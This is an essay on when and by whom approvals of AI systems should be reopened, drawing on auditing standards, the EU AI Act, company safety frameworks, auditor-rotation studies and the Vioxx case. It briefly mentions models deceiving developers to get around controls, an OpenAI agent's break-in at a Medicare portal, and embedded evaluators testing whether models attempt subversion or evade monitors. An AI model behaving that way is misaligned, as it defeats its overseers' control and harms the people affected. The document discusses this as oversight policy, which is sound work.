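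The new version of the PCAOB's *AS 2901* takes effect on 15 December 2026. Under it, an auditor who did not obtain enough evidence for the opinion must either obtain that evidence or follow the steps in AS 2905 to prevent further reliance on the report. King & Spalding's *PCAOB Staff Issues Two Guidance Documents Related to New Quality Control Standard* (2024) notes that, under the new standard, auditors must also respond to a deficiency when the opinion is still supported, unless it is probable that nobody is relying on the report.

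Under AS 2905, the auditor must act only if a critic's information turns out to be reliable and important, but under the new AS 2901 it is enough to show that the approval lacked support. The auditor then has to supply the support or give up the approval. Suppose a colleague of Halloran's notices that the March test contained no brand names. Even if no patient has complained and the checker might handle brand names well, Halloran would have to test the checker on them or tell the pharmacies to stop relying on the approval.

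The new standard also makes it harder for auditors to claim that nobody still relies on their report. In general, if a company's latest filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had to include the report, that is evidence that people are relying on it. An equivalent for AI would be to assume that customers rely on an approval for as long as the developer advertises it.

The auditor can still conclude that the opinion has enough support despite the failing. But PCAOB (2024), the release that introduced the quality control standard QC 1000, requires the firm to record the basis for that conclusion. If Halloran had to do the same, a colleague could later check whether the reasons were sound.

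### Did the 2026 amendments change this?

QC 1000 takes effect on the same day as the new AS 2901. The PCAOB softened QC 1000 this year after complaints about cost, but the amendments do not appear to alter AS 2901. The PCAOB's 9 September summary (PCAOB, 2026) does not mention AS 2901. Outside QC 1000, the June draft in the PCAOB's *Supplemental Request for Comment* (2026) changed only a reporting rule and some forms, and Ho reports in *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism* that the final version was substantially similar.

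A notice in the Federal Register (2025) postponed the package by a year without changing its text. Bramwell (2026) reports in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'* that the SEC approved the amendments on 2 November. Prickett (2026) confirms in *QC 1000 amendments approved a month before new accounting quality regulation* that the effective date is still 15 December.

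QC 1000 originally required a firm that found a deficiency in one audit to check whether other audits had a similar one. Under one amendment, the firm now has to do this only if the deficiency led, or could lead, to an opinion without enough evidence or to a wrong overall conclusion. The regulator gives the example of an audit team that failed to confirm a client's cash balances with the bank. Even if that client held too little cash for the omission to matter, the firm must consider other clients, because the same omission could be serious for a company with a lot of cash.

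AI auditors could use this rule too. If Halloran left brand names out of one test of a prescription checker, every other such test Halloran ran may have the same omission. A re-review that looks only at the product in the complaint would miss this.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has four main provisions on reopening an approval of a *high-risk* system, such as one that screens job applicants.

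| Provision | What reopens the approval | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Article 20 | The developer has reason to consider that the system breaks the Act's rules | The developer immediately corrects, withdraws, disables or recalls it |
| Article 43 | Someone substantially modifies the system | It goes through a new conformity assessment |
| Article 44 | The certifier finds that the system no longer meets the requirements | The certifier restricts, suspends or withdraws the certificate, unless the developer fixes the problem by a deadline |
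| Article 82 | A national authority finds that the system follows the rules but is still a risk | The authority orders the company to remove the risk |

Article 20 applies when the developer has *reason* to consider that the system breaks the rules, even if the developer hasn't concluded that it does. A developer that has received many complaints but not read them might therefore be in breach. The Act also requires developers to collect and analyse data on how their high-risk systems perform after sale. American auditors have no comparable duty to keep checking for problems after they sign their report.

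A *substantial modification* is a change that the developer did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The definition covers changed systems and changed uses, which AS 2905 would leave out. But a developer may be able to avoid a second assessment by describing future updates very broadly in the first.

Article 82 is unusual because nobody has to admit a mistake. The authority can accept that the assessment was correct and still order changes.

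The certifier in Article 44 has more discretion. It judges a system that it certified itself and decides how long the developer has to fix the problem, although the Act requires it to give reasons and provides for an appeal. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, though, the developer carries out the conformity assessment alone. There is then no outside certifier to withdraw a certificate, and the main external check is the national authority.

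None of this will have much effect soon. Cooley reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Those sections contain Article 20 and the rules on which systems count as high-risk. The other three articles in the table fall outside those sections but have little to apply to until the high-risk rules start. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly.

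General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, come under separate rules, where the duty to reconsider is more explicit. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus also gave the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, a bigger role in enforcement. Under the EU's 2025 code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, a company must justify releasing a model that could pose large-scale risks, and must update that justification if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined it. New evidence that the original tests were a poor guide to real use can be enough to require an update. This duty is the nearest AI equivalent to the new AS 2901, though the company itself judges what counts as "materially".

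### What the companies promise

The three companies' own safety frameworks are looser. They also change often, so the date of each version matters.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability not covered by an existing safeguards report. Most of its examples are changes, such as letting customers fine-tune a model, releasing its weights, or an update that makes it unexpectedly more capable. A fault that was there from the start is less clearly covered. Under the framework, a finding against a released model goes back to the people who released it. An internal safety group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee can oversee the decision.

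The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, had a more specific rule for missed faults. If Anthropic found that it had underestimated a deployed model, and the model could in fact pass the tests for a dangerous capability, its first steps would be to stop deploying the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. The version of February 2026 relies more on a schedule, with a published risk report every three to six months, so nobody has to decide that a complaint is serious enough to start a review. But evidence that arrives just after one report could wait months for the next.

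Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework, staff update a model's safety case after release as they test the model with attacks and revise their assessment of the threats. The framework doesn't state what result would require the company to withdraw a model. However, the company's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro came with a four-month limit for successor models, whereas certificates under the EU AI Act can last four or five years.

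When an approval has an expiry date, the reviewer has to make the case for it again once it lapses, without a critic having to prove that the old case was wrong. But renewal can become a formality, particularly if the same reviewer updates the date on last year's document.

### Reporting an incident is a different duty

New American laws on AI incidents set much firmer deadlines. Under California's SB 53, a developer of frontier models has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours.

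These deadlines govern when a company must report an incident to the authorities, but they do not require anyone to reconsider whether the model should have been on the market. A company could meet them by reporting an incident on the first day, without reopening its approval.

Many findings that should reverse an approval also don't legally count as incidents. California's definition includes a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A test showing that a released model could help an amateur make a pathogen would probably not qualify if nobody had used it that way. On the published facts, the break-in by OpenAI's agent at the Australian Medicare portal might not qualify either. Incident laws are therefore least reliable before anybody has been hurt, when withdrawing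 an approval does the most good.

Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a high-risk system must report a serious incident, normally within 15 days, and then investigate it, assess the risk and take corrective action, though this still leaves the developer to judge its own product.

### Deciding in advance

Under all these rules, someone has to judge whether a finding is "material" or "reliable" after it arrives. The alternative is to set the criteria beforehand, as Halloran could in the March record.

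Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in "Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain", found that managers tended to persist with a failing new product. Committing them beforehand to a rule for stopping reduced this tendency, as did giving the decision to someone new. The experiments are encouraging because the product's backers had already launched it. But sales figures are easier to interpret than safety evidence, and the managers did not risk being blamed for injuries. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiments with AI auditors.

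Halloran could write a rule of this kind in March. Suppose the pharmacies run 400 known dangerous pairs through the checker every month, and Halloran agrees to reopen the approval if it misses five or more. A checker that misses 1 pair in 200, the most the approval allows, will miss two a month on average and reach five in about 5% of months. A checker that misses 1 in 50 will miss eight a month on average and reach five in about 90% of months, so the rule would probably catch it in the first month.

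It would also produce false alarms. Over a year, a checker that just meets the standard has a 48% chance of triggering the rule at least once. How much an alarm should raise suspicion also depends on the record before it. If Halloran starts from a 5% chance that the checker is the bad kind, an alarm in the first month raises that chance to about 47%. An alarm after one clean month raises it only to just under 9%, which is close to the point where withdrawal becomes the better choice. The rule should therefore trigger a suspension and a re-review, and whoever weighs the whole record should decide on withdrawal.

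A trigger can fail in less obvious ways. It does nothing if nobody runs the 400 pairs. A developer that controls the data could quietly stop sending it, so missing data should also count as a trigger. Halloran could keep the total at four by classifying the fifth miss as a typing error, so somebody else should count the misses. And a rule written in March covers only the faults Halloran could imagine then. A list without brand names would not have caught the problem the pharmacist found, even if everyone had followed the rule.

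California's SB 53 requires something similar but weaker. The largest developers must describe any criteria that trigger an update of their safety frameworks, but the criteria don't have to be numerical or lead to the re-review of a particular model.

### Getting past the original reviewer

No list of triggers is complete, so people who find something unexpected need a way to raise it with someone other than the person who signed the approval. The pharmacist has no such route if every complaint goes to Halloran. AS 2905 lets an auditor act when a client won't cooperate, but it doesn't provide a route for a junior colleague who thinks the auditor is wrong.

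The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants, lets employees who disagree with an established decision on technical, legal or policy grounds file a *differing professional opinion*. A panel of people who weren't involved in the decision examines it, a senior manager answers in writing, and the employee can appeal.

In 2013 Michael Peck, who had been the NRC's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the programme to challenge the plant's continued operation. New research on nearby faults suggested that an earthquake could shake the plant harder than part of its original safety analysis assumed. Peck argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that it still met its licence terms. The NRC answered that an earlier analysis of a different fault already covered shaking of that strength. It rejected his opinion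 and, in September 2014, his appeal.

That outcome doesn't show whether the programme works. The NRC may have been right, or it may have been defending its earlier position with better documentation. But Peck did get a detailed written answer that outside engineers could examine, while the pharmacist whose log Halloran attributes to a typing error gets no such answer.

AI companies have begun to build similar routes. Anthropic's October 2024 policy promised staff a way to report breaches of the policy anonymously. Reports about the officer in charge of the policy could go to the board. SB 53 requires the largest developers to let employees report anonymously within the company if they believe in good faith that its activities pose a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. The company has to update the employee every month and share the reports with its directors every quarter. Both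 routes are designed for misconduct or grave danger, so an engineer who only thinks that a colleague misread a test may not feel entitled to use them. The NRC's programme suits that kind of disagreement better because employees can use it without accusing anyone.

Financial auditing has just moved the other way. The September amendments to QC 1000 dropped a planned requirement that firms auditing more than 100 listed companies appoint at least one independent person to evaluate the firm's judgments about its own quality control. Ho reports that the chairman argued this person would have had reasons to keep the firm happy, because the firm would have chosen and paid them and could have dismissed them. A group of investor advisers wanted to keep the requirement, and one board member, George Botic, regretted that it was dropped even for the five largest firms. The chairman's objection is fair,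 but it applies equally to the outside auditors that AI companies are hiring this month.

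## Who should carry out the re-review?

Halloran knows the prescription checker better than any other outsider. A fresh reviewer would have to work out why the March test used those 300 pairs of drugs, but would have no approval to defend. In auditing and banking, people who take over someone else's work tend to expose old mistakes sooner. The advantage looks modest, though, and some of it may have other causes. Nobody seems to have made this comparison for reviewers of AI systems.

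### A new audit firm

Singer and Zhang (2018), in *Auditor Tenure and the Timeliness of Misstatement Discovery*, measured how long errors survived in the accounts of American companies. For 3,465 misstatements from 2000 to 2013, they counted how many annual reports in a row each one affected. An error that the company corrected before the annual report came out counted as zero. They then checked how long the auditor had served the client when the error began.

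Errors affected an average of 0.92 annual reports where the auditor had served for three years or less, and 1.49 where the auditor had served for 11 years or more. Much of that gap reflects differences between the companies. Long-serving auditors tend to have bigger clients, for example, and errors at big companies take longer to find. After adjusting for such differences, Singer and Zhang estimated that errors were 9.4% shorter under new auditors than under auditors who had served four to ten years, and 6.4% longer under the longest-serving auditors. For an error that would otherwise last two years, a 9.4% reduction is about ten weeks.

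Most earlier researchers had concluded the opposite, that audits improve as the auditor gets to know the client. But companies with bad accounts are more likely to fall out with their auditors, so bad accounts may have caused the short relationships. Singer and Zhang avoided this problem by measuring the auditor's tenure only up to the start of the error, but they couldn't rule out other differences between the companies. Their data also left out errors that nobody found, and they did not examine whether the auditor, the company or a regulator had found the errors it did include.

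The collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen in 2002 provided a better test, because its clients had to find a new auditor whether or not their accounts were sound. Singer and Zhang compared 87 former clients, whose misstatements had begun in 2000 or 2001 and were still continuing when the new auditor arrived, with 868 misstatements that began at the same time at companies of similar size that kept the same auditor throughout, each using another big audit firm. The errors at Andersen's former clients affected 2.98 annual reports on average, against 3.43 at the other companies, a difference of about five and a half months.

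This comparison closely resembles the choice between Halloran and a new reviewer. An auditor who had stayed with a client could correct an error from 2001 only by admitting that their own firm had approved the wrong figures, while a new auditor could blame Andersen. The advantage was smaller at companies that had probably followed their old audit team to its new employer, as one would expect if it came from having new people examine the accounts.

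Another possible cause is that Andersen's successors were suspicious of its work after it collapsed in the scandal over the energy company Enron, and so checked all its former clients with unusual care. If so, the effect should have been greatest among clients of the Andersen offices involved in notorious cases. Singer and Zhang found no such pattern, but only about 16% of the 87 companies had used those offices, which is too few to rule out suspicion as a cause.

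The delay builds up early in the relationship. During the first ten years, each extra year with the same auditor made errors last about 2% longer. Singer and Zhang found no further increase after ten years, though errors still lasted longer under the longest-serving auditors than under those with medium tenure. The EU generally makes listed companies change audit firms after ten years. On these figures, that is too late to prevent most of the delay, and an AI company that wanted a new auditor's perspective would have to change its outside auditor sooner.

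### A new person at the same firm

A cheaper option is to keep the firm and replace the person in charge. American rules require audit firms to change the lead partner on an audit every five years. Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans (2017), in *U.S. Audit Partner Rotations*, identified these changes from public letters between companies and the SEC that named the partner. They found that discoveries and announcements of restatements increased after a new partner took over, but found no change in how often companies misstated their accounts. This suggests that new partners are better at exposing old errors than at preventing new ones.

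*On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017) uses confidential PCAOB data to examine 17,903 yearly audits of 3,333 companies by six large firms. On most measures, including misstated accounts and faults found by inspectors, quality did not decline over a partner's five years. The one exception was that companies announced more restatements in the first two years after a new partner arrived, which agrees with Laurion and colleagues. Of the measures used, announced restatements are the closest to reversing an approval.

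Using a new reviewer takes extra time and money. Gipper and colleagues found that audits took more hours in the first two years under a new partner. Changing firms is more expensive still, and can add up to 20% to the cost of the first audit, according to a government estimate that Singer and Zhang cite. New firms were more likely than established ones to report serious weaknesses in a client's financial controls, but the PCAOB's inspectors were also more likely to find fault with the new firms' work. A new reviewer may therefore catch Halloran's mistakes but make others that Halloran would have avoided.

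Audit firms try to limit the loss of knowledge. The pattern of working hours at large clients suggested to Gipper and colleagues that the incoming partner often "shadows" the outgoing one before taking over. Shadowing makes sense for a routine handover but is risky in a re-review. If Halloran spends a week going through the file with a successor and mentions that brand names are an edge case, the successor may adopt Halloran's opinion along with the facts. It would be safer for the successor to send Halloran written questions about how the test worked, and to ask for Halloran's view of the finding last.

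### Restatements that follow a change of auditor

One official statistic seems to support using fresh reviewers much more strongly than these studies do. According to the PCAOB's *Data Points* (2025), an average of 29% of the companies that announced a serious, or "Big R", restatement between 2005 and 2024 had changed auditor in the previous year. Only 11% of companies in general changed auditor in an average year.

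About 3% of companies a year announced a restatement of this kind. Together, the three figures imply a rate of roughly 8% for companies that had just changed auditor (0.03 × 0.29 ÷ 0.11) and 2.4% for the rest. Companies that had just changed auditor were therefore about three times as likely to announce a serious restatement, although more than nine in ten of them did not.

This does not show that the new auditors found the errors. The old auditor may have found the problem, argued with the client about it and left before the announcement. A company in financial trouble may be more likely both to misstate its accounts and to look for a cheaper auditor. New executives may replace the auditor and re-examine the old accounts themselves. Gipper and colleagues found direct evidence that bad news can cause a reviewer to leave. Restatements and critical inspections were more likely to have occurred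 before a partner left an audit early for no obvious reason.

The Andersen comparison is better evidence because the clients had to change auditors, and it points to a difference of months rather than a threefold one. AI companies will soon produce similar statistics. If developers that replace their outside auditor in 2028 later withdraw more models, that alone won't prove the new auditors were more honest.

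### Bankers and bad loans

A banker who approves a loan may later have to admit that the borrower won't repay it. Barry Staw had seen students escalate their investment in a failing division, and he looked for the same behaviour in real banks. In "Escalation at the Credit Window", Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) followed 132 Californian banks over nine years. After senior executives left, their banks set aside more money for loan losses and wrote off more bad loans.

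The new executives had not made those loans, so they could abandon them without admitting a mistake. But they also had a reason to be too harsh, because a new executive who writes off many loans in the first year can blame the losses on a predecessor, and any loan that recovers makes later results look better. A new reviewer of an AI system could face a similar temptation, since withdrawing a predecessor's approval looks vigilant and removes the risk of blame for a later accident. New reviewers have no earlier decision to defend, but they may still be biased, so they should write down their reasons too.

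Someone also has to decide that a case needs handing over. "Banking on Commitment" (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) studied a bank that tried to stop its lenders from persisting with bad borrowers. If a borrower's risk rating got bad enough, the bank monitored the loan more closely or gave it to a different decision-maker. Both measures seemed to reduce escalation, but the lenders became unwilling to put borrowers into the risk categories that would trigger them.

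The same thing could happen under any rule that sends only "serious" findings to a fresh reviewer. If Halloran grades the complaints, Halloran can keep the case by grading them all as minor. One solution is to give every approval to a fresh reviewer after a fixed time, regardless of the complaints. Another is to have a fresh reviewer regrade a random sample of the minor ones. If Halloran graded 40 complaints as minor and was wrong about five, a sample of ten would include at least one of the five about 78% of the time. Knowing this in advance might discourage Halloran from grading complaints as minor just to keep the case.

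### Hiding the earlier verdict

A new reviewer who knows that a respected colleague approved the system may simply agree, as the FBI's second examiner may have done in the Mayfield case. A *blind re-review* prevents this by hiding the earlier verdict from the new reviewer.

"Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications" (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006) reports a small experiment that used the notoriety of the Mayfield case. Five experienced fingerprint examiners received a pair of prints, supposedly the ones the FBI had wrongly matched to Mayfield. In fact, each examiner had declared that same pair a match in a real case about five years earlier. Three now said the prints did not match, a fourth could not decide, and only one stood by the original judgment.

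The experiment involved only five people, so it can't show how often this happens. But it suggests that a rumour that an approval was a mistake can mislead a reviewer as badly as the approval itself, so a blind re-review should hide both. It should also hide them from LLM judges, because a false note from an earlier reviewer can make them change a correct verdict.

Hiding too much from the reviewer causes a different error. A fresh reviewer who knew nothing about the March test would start from even odds, so after the hospital reported a fault, they would put the chance that the checker is unsafe at 80% instead of 17%. The reviewer therefore needs the March evidence, but not Halloran's opinion of it. The two are hard to separate, because anyone who learns that the checker caught all 300 dangerous pairs can guess what Halloran concluded.

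Reviewers can solve most of this problem by working in a fixed order. The reviewer first reads only the hospital's report, estimates its likelihood ratio and writes the figure down, then opens the March file and combines the figure with what the file contains. Forensic scientists recommend a similar procedure, *linear sequential unmasking*, in which examiners record their judgment of the crime-scene evidence before they see material that might influence them.

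Blinding works less well for a famous model, because the reviewer will have read the news. Even with an obscure product, the reviewer may guess that the re-review was prompted by a problem. An organisation can make that guess less reliable by also sending reviewers some approvals that nobody has complained about.

### Dissenters and devil's advocates

Organisations often can't bring in a complete outsider, so they ask a member of the team to argue the other side. In "Productive conflict in group decision making", Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) compared such a *devil's advocate* with genuine disagreement. They put 201 employees and managers from companies and public bodies into groups of three. In some groups, all three privately favoured the same option before they met, while in others one member preferred a different option from the other two. Some groups of each kind used a devil's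 advocate.

The researchers looked at whether the groups asked for information that supported their preferred choice. Genuine disagreement did more to prevent this bias than a devil's advocate did. This seemed to be partly because groups whose members really disagreed were less confident. Colleagues who know a critic is only playing a part have less reason to doubt their own view.

This experiment measured what groups chose to read, so it can't show that the groups with a real dissenter would have made better decisions. The assigned dissenters also played their role in only a single discussion. The outsiders who reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case also had an assigned role, which was to try to show that the system was unsafe, but they had three months to look for evidence and found specific gaps. An assigned critic with enough time and access may be much more useful than one who speaks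 for ten minutes at the end of a meeting.

To find real dissenters, an organisation has to ask people what they think before the group discusses the case. At OpenAI, some expert testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update before its release. If a company records who had such doubts when it approved the system, it knows whom to put on the re-review team later. Those people will have a stake in proving their earlier judgment right, so they should not make up the whole team.

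### Separating approval from safety: the Vioxx debate

These designs all concern individuals or small groups. An organisation can also make one department responsible for approvals and another for later safety decisions. Americans debated this separation at length after the withdrawal of Vioxx, a painkiller that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved in 1999.

In 2000, a large trial found several times as many heart attacks among patients on Vioxx as among those on an older painkiller, naproxen. The manufacturer, Merck, suggested that naproxen protected the heart and that Vioxx did no harm. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not rule this out. The FDA added the results to the drug's label in April 2002. In September 2004, Merck withdrew Vioxx after another trial found more heart attacks and strokes among patients on the drug than among those on a placebo.

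Two months later, David Graham, a scientist in the FDA's drug safety office, told a Senate committee that the agency had a built-in conflict of interest because the office that approved new drugs also decided what to do when safety problems emerged. The safety office could investigate and advise, but it could not act. Some critics wanted an independent safety body that could overrule the people who had approved a drug.

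There is a good argument against complete separation. A drug that causes some heart attacks may still be worth having if it helps many people who can't take anything else, and somebody has to weigh the harm against the benefit. An office responsible only for safety will be blamed for leaving a dangerous drug on the market but hardly at all for removing a useful one, so it may be too strict, just as an approving office may be too lenient. In *The Future of Drug Safety* (2006), the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, proposed as a compromise that the two offices share authority over safety decisions after approval.

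The Vioxx case doesn't prove that the FDA's reviewers were protecting their earlier decision. Merck's explanation was plausible in 2000, and experts who had not approved the drug also disagreed about it. In February 2005, an advisory panel voted 17 to 15 that Vioxx could return to the market. Harris and Berenson reported in the New York Times that ten of the 32 panel members had consulted for makers of this type of painkiller, and that they voted 9 to 1 in favour while the rest voted 14 to 8 against. The ten may have held their views before any company hired them, but the vote shows why it isn't enough to check that a reviewer took no part in the approval.

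A company that uses the prescription checker could share authority by letting either Halloran or a separate safety reviewer suspend the approval, but requiring both to restore it. This rule works well when a mistaken suspension does little harm. It would be a poor rule for a system that hospitals can't safely do without for a week.

### Outside evaluators at OpenAI

In autumn 2026, AI companies began trying another arrangement, in which outsiders work temporarily inside the company. These *embedded evaluators* are supposed to combine a fresh reviewer's distance with an insider's knowledge. A dispute between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, shows how much this arrangement depends on who decides what the evaluators can see.

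Sam Altman promised on 12 September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Later that month, Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders who test only the finished model will miss problems that arise earlier in its development. On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its four partners in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo would spend four months inside OpenAI, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

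Their task was to assess four claims about *subversion*, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the measures that keep it aligned or under control. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), offered access for the first stage to "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints", as well as training data, test results, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers.

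Critics thought even this was too narrow. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if employees not on a pre-approved list contacted Apollo's team, the team would have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

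The disagreement sharpened in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). Chen added that OpenAI was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence its decision while talks were continuing.

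The two accounts may differ less than they seem to, because Chen was talking about *initial* access and Meinke about the full scope. OpenAI could have offered limited access to start with, which Apollo took to be the whole offer. The announcement does not settle the scope, because "selected" leaves the choice to OpenAI, but it does refer to models in the plural and to monitoring systems as well as training. If Meinke's description is accurate and OpenAI offers no further access, it is offering less than it announced.

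The scope matters because each of the four claims needs different evidence.

| Claim Apollo was to assess | What the evaluators would need | Would one part of one model's training be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Data and checkpoints from the whole of training | Only for that part |
| Strong tests do not provoke subversion | The models themselves, and computing power to test them | No |
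| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | Records of how staff use the models | No |
| Monitors would detect reasoning about subversion | Models' written reasoning and the monitoring systems | No, or only partly |

Even for the first claim, a clean result from a small part of training would be weak evidence. Suppose a model's training has ten parts, and there is a 20% chance that exactly one of them, equally likely to be any of the ten, rewarded subversion. If evaluators examine one part thoroughly and find nothing wrong, the chance falls only to about 18%. Customers who heard that Apollo had "found no problem" might be far more reassured than such a small drop justifies.

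Apollo has worked with OpenAI on several studies, including one that tested OpenAI's methods for preventing scheming, so it knows the systems but might be slow to see a flaw in its own earlier work. It had also argued publicly for broad access before complaining that OpenAI hadn't provided it. Neither point makes the complaint wrong, and OpenAI has at least as strong an interest in defending the access it offered.

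Apollo's agreement does give it some protection. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two planned reports, even if that information is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, so readers will at least know where evidence is missing.

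Transluce has a similar six-week agreement with OpenAI, and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives more detail about how to settle disputes. OpenAI decides whether to grant further access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. Transluce accepts no payment, and it can take a disagreement to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the full, unredacted report.

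The committee's role could matter more than the extra access. Before the pilot began, Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on real decisions. Apollo and Transluce can investigate and publish but can't withdraw a model, which leaves them in much the same position as the FDA's safety office at the time of Vioxx. Sending their findings straight to the committee at least ensures that someone other than the staff who approved the model will read them in full.

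## Does the way a finding is written affect whether it is accepted?

A board committee can read a finding and still misunderstand it, reject it or do nothing about it. Good writing helps with some of these problems more than others. Halloran *understands* a finding about the prescription checker if they can say what failed, how often, and which part of the March approval is now in doubt. Halloran *believes* it if their estimate of the chance that the checker is unsafe rises by about as much as the evidence warrants. Halloran *acts* on it by suspending, narrowing or withdrawing the approval when the new estimate justifies it.

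Suppose 90% of reviewers understand a sound finding, 80% of those believe it, and half of those who believe it act on it. Then 36% of reviewers act on the finding. If better writing made every reviewer understand it, that figure would rise only to 40%. If understanding stayed at 90% but three-quarters of those who believed the finding acted on it, the figure would rise to 54%.

Nobody seems to have tested how AI auditors respond to the same finding written in different ways. The related experiments come from politics, government, health care and ordinary workplaces. For AI, there are some proposed templates and a few public disputes about who may edit a report.

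### Graphs and comparisons

Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler tested ways of getting people to accept unwelcome facts in "The roles of information deficits and identity threat in the prevalence of misperceptions" (2019). Their three experiments with Americans covered insurgent attacks in Iraq after the 2007 troop surge, job growth under Barack Obama, and rising global temperatures. In all three, a graph of the relevant figures reduced false beliefs. In the temperature experiment, the graph worked better than equivalent text.

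The second method was *self-affirmation*, in which people write about a value that matters to them. The theory is that people who feel good about themselves find it easier to admit they were wrong. Nyhan and Reifler found some evidence that self-affirmation reduced false beliefs when people received no other information, but it did not consistently make them more willing to accept unwelcome facts. These results give little support to the idea that auditors can make a finding easier to accept by opening with kind words.

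The graphs showed simple trends that were hard to misread. AI findings are often less clear-cut, because reviewers may disagree about whether a test was realistic as well as about its result. A graph can clarify the result, but it can't show whether the test was good.

Comparison is another way to make a number easier to understand. Christopher Hsee (1996) asked people how much they would pay for two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and was as good as new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered $24 if it was the intact one and $20 if it was the torn one. People who saw both offered $19 for the intact one and $27 for the torn one. Without a comparison, people couldn't tell whether 10,000 entries was a lot.

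In "Understanding and increasing policymakers' sensitivity to program impact", Mattie Toma and Elizabeth Bell (2024) found a similar problem among US government officials, who put a value on programmes whose impact varied. When the officials saw one programme at a time, the elasticity of their valuations was about 0.33, so doubling a programme's impact would raise its value to them by only about a quarter. Seeing two programmes side by side raised the elasticity by about 0.2, so doubling the impact would raise the value by more than 40%. Converting the total cost into a yearly cost per person had about the same effect.

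If a critic writes that the prescription checker misses 3 dangerous pairs in 100, Halloran may think that catching 97% is quite good, unless the next line gives the March approval's limit of 1 in 200, which makes it obvious that the checker isn't good enough. Showing the miss rate and the limit together may also encourage a more balanced search, since students in the Munich experiments requested reading that was less one-sided when they saw all the summaries at once.

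The author still has to compare the error rate of 3 in 100 with the 1 in 200 to show whether the approval holds. The rate might look excellent next to that of an overworked pharmacist with no checker, but that comparison only helps decide whether patients are better off with a faulty checker than with none.

### From belief to action

People can accept a correction without changing what they do. Nyhan and colleagues (2020) corrected claims that Donald Trump made about crime and unemployment in the 2016 campaign. The corrections made his supporters' factual beliefs more accurate but had little effect on how favourably they viewed him. Halloran could similarly accept that the checker misses brand names and still think it deserves its approval.

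Health researchers have done the most work on whether people act on findings. In *audit and feedback*, someone measures how often doctors or nurses follow recommended practice and shows them the results. The largest review of such trials, a 2025 Cochrane review by Noah Ivers's team, covers 292 studies. Feedback increased the desired practice by 6.2 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2). The median increase was only 2.7 points, so a minority of studies with large increases account for much of the average.

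The effect tended to be larger when the feedback:

- concerned an important problem with plenty of room for improvement
- measured the individual's own work instead of the whole team's
- compared it with a benchmark or with the best-performing colleagues
- came with a specific plan of action
- involved a local colleague whom the recipient already knew

A report's author controls only some of these features. The review identified most of them by comparing trials that also differed in other ways, so adding an action plan to a weak report may not produce the same gain. The doctors were also learning about routine habits they could quietly change the next week, whereas Halloran has to tell a client and the public that a signed statement was false.

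Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi (1996) pooled 607 effects and 23,663 observations from experiments on feedback. On average, feedback improved performance (d = 0.41), but in more than a third of cases it made performance worse. They argued that feedback becomes less effective as it draws attention away from the task and toward the self. Feedback that threatened people's self-esteem had an average effect of only 0.08, compared with 0.47 for feedback that didn't. The average effect was 0.43 when feedback gave the correct solution and 0.25 when it didn't.

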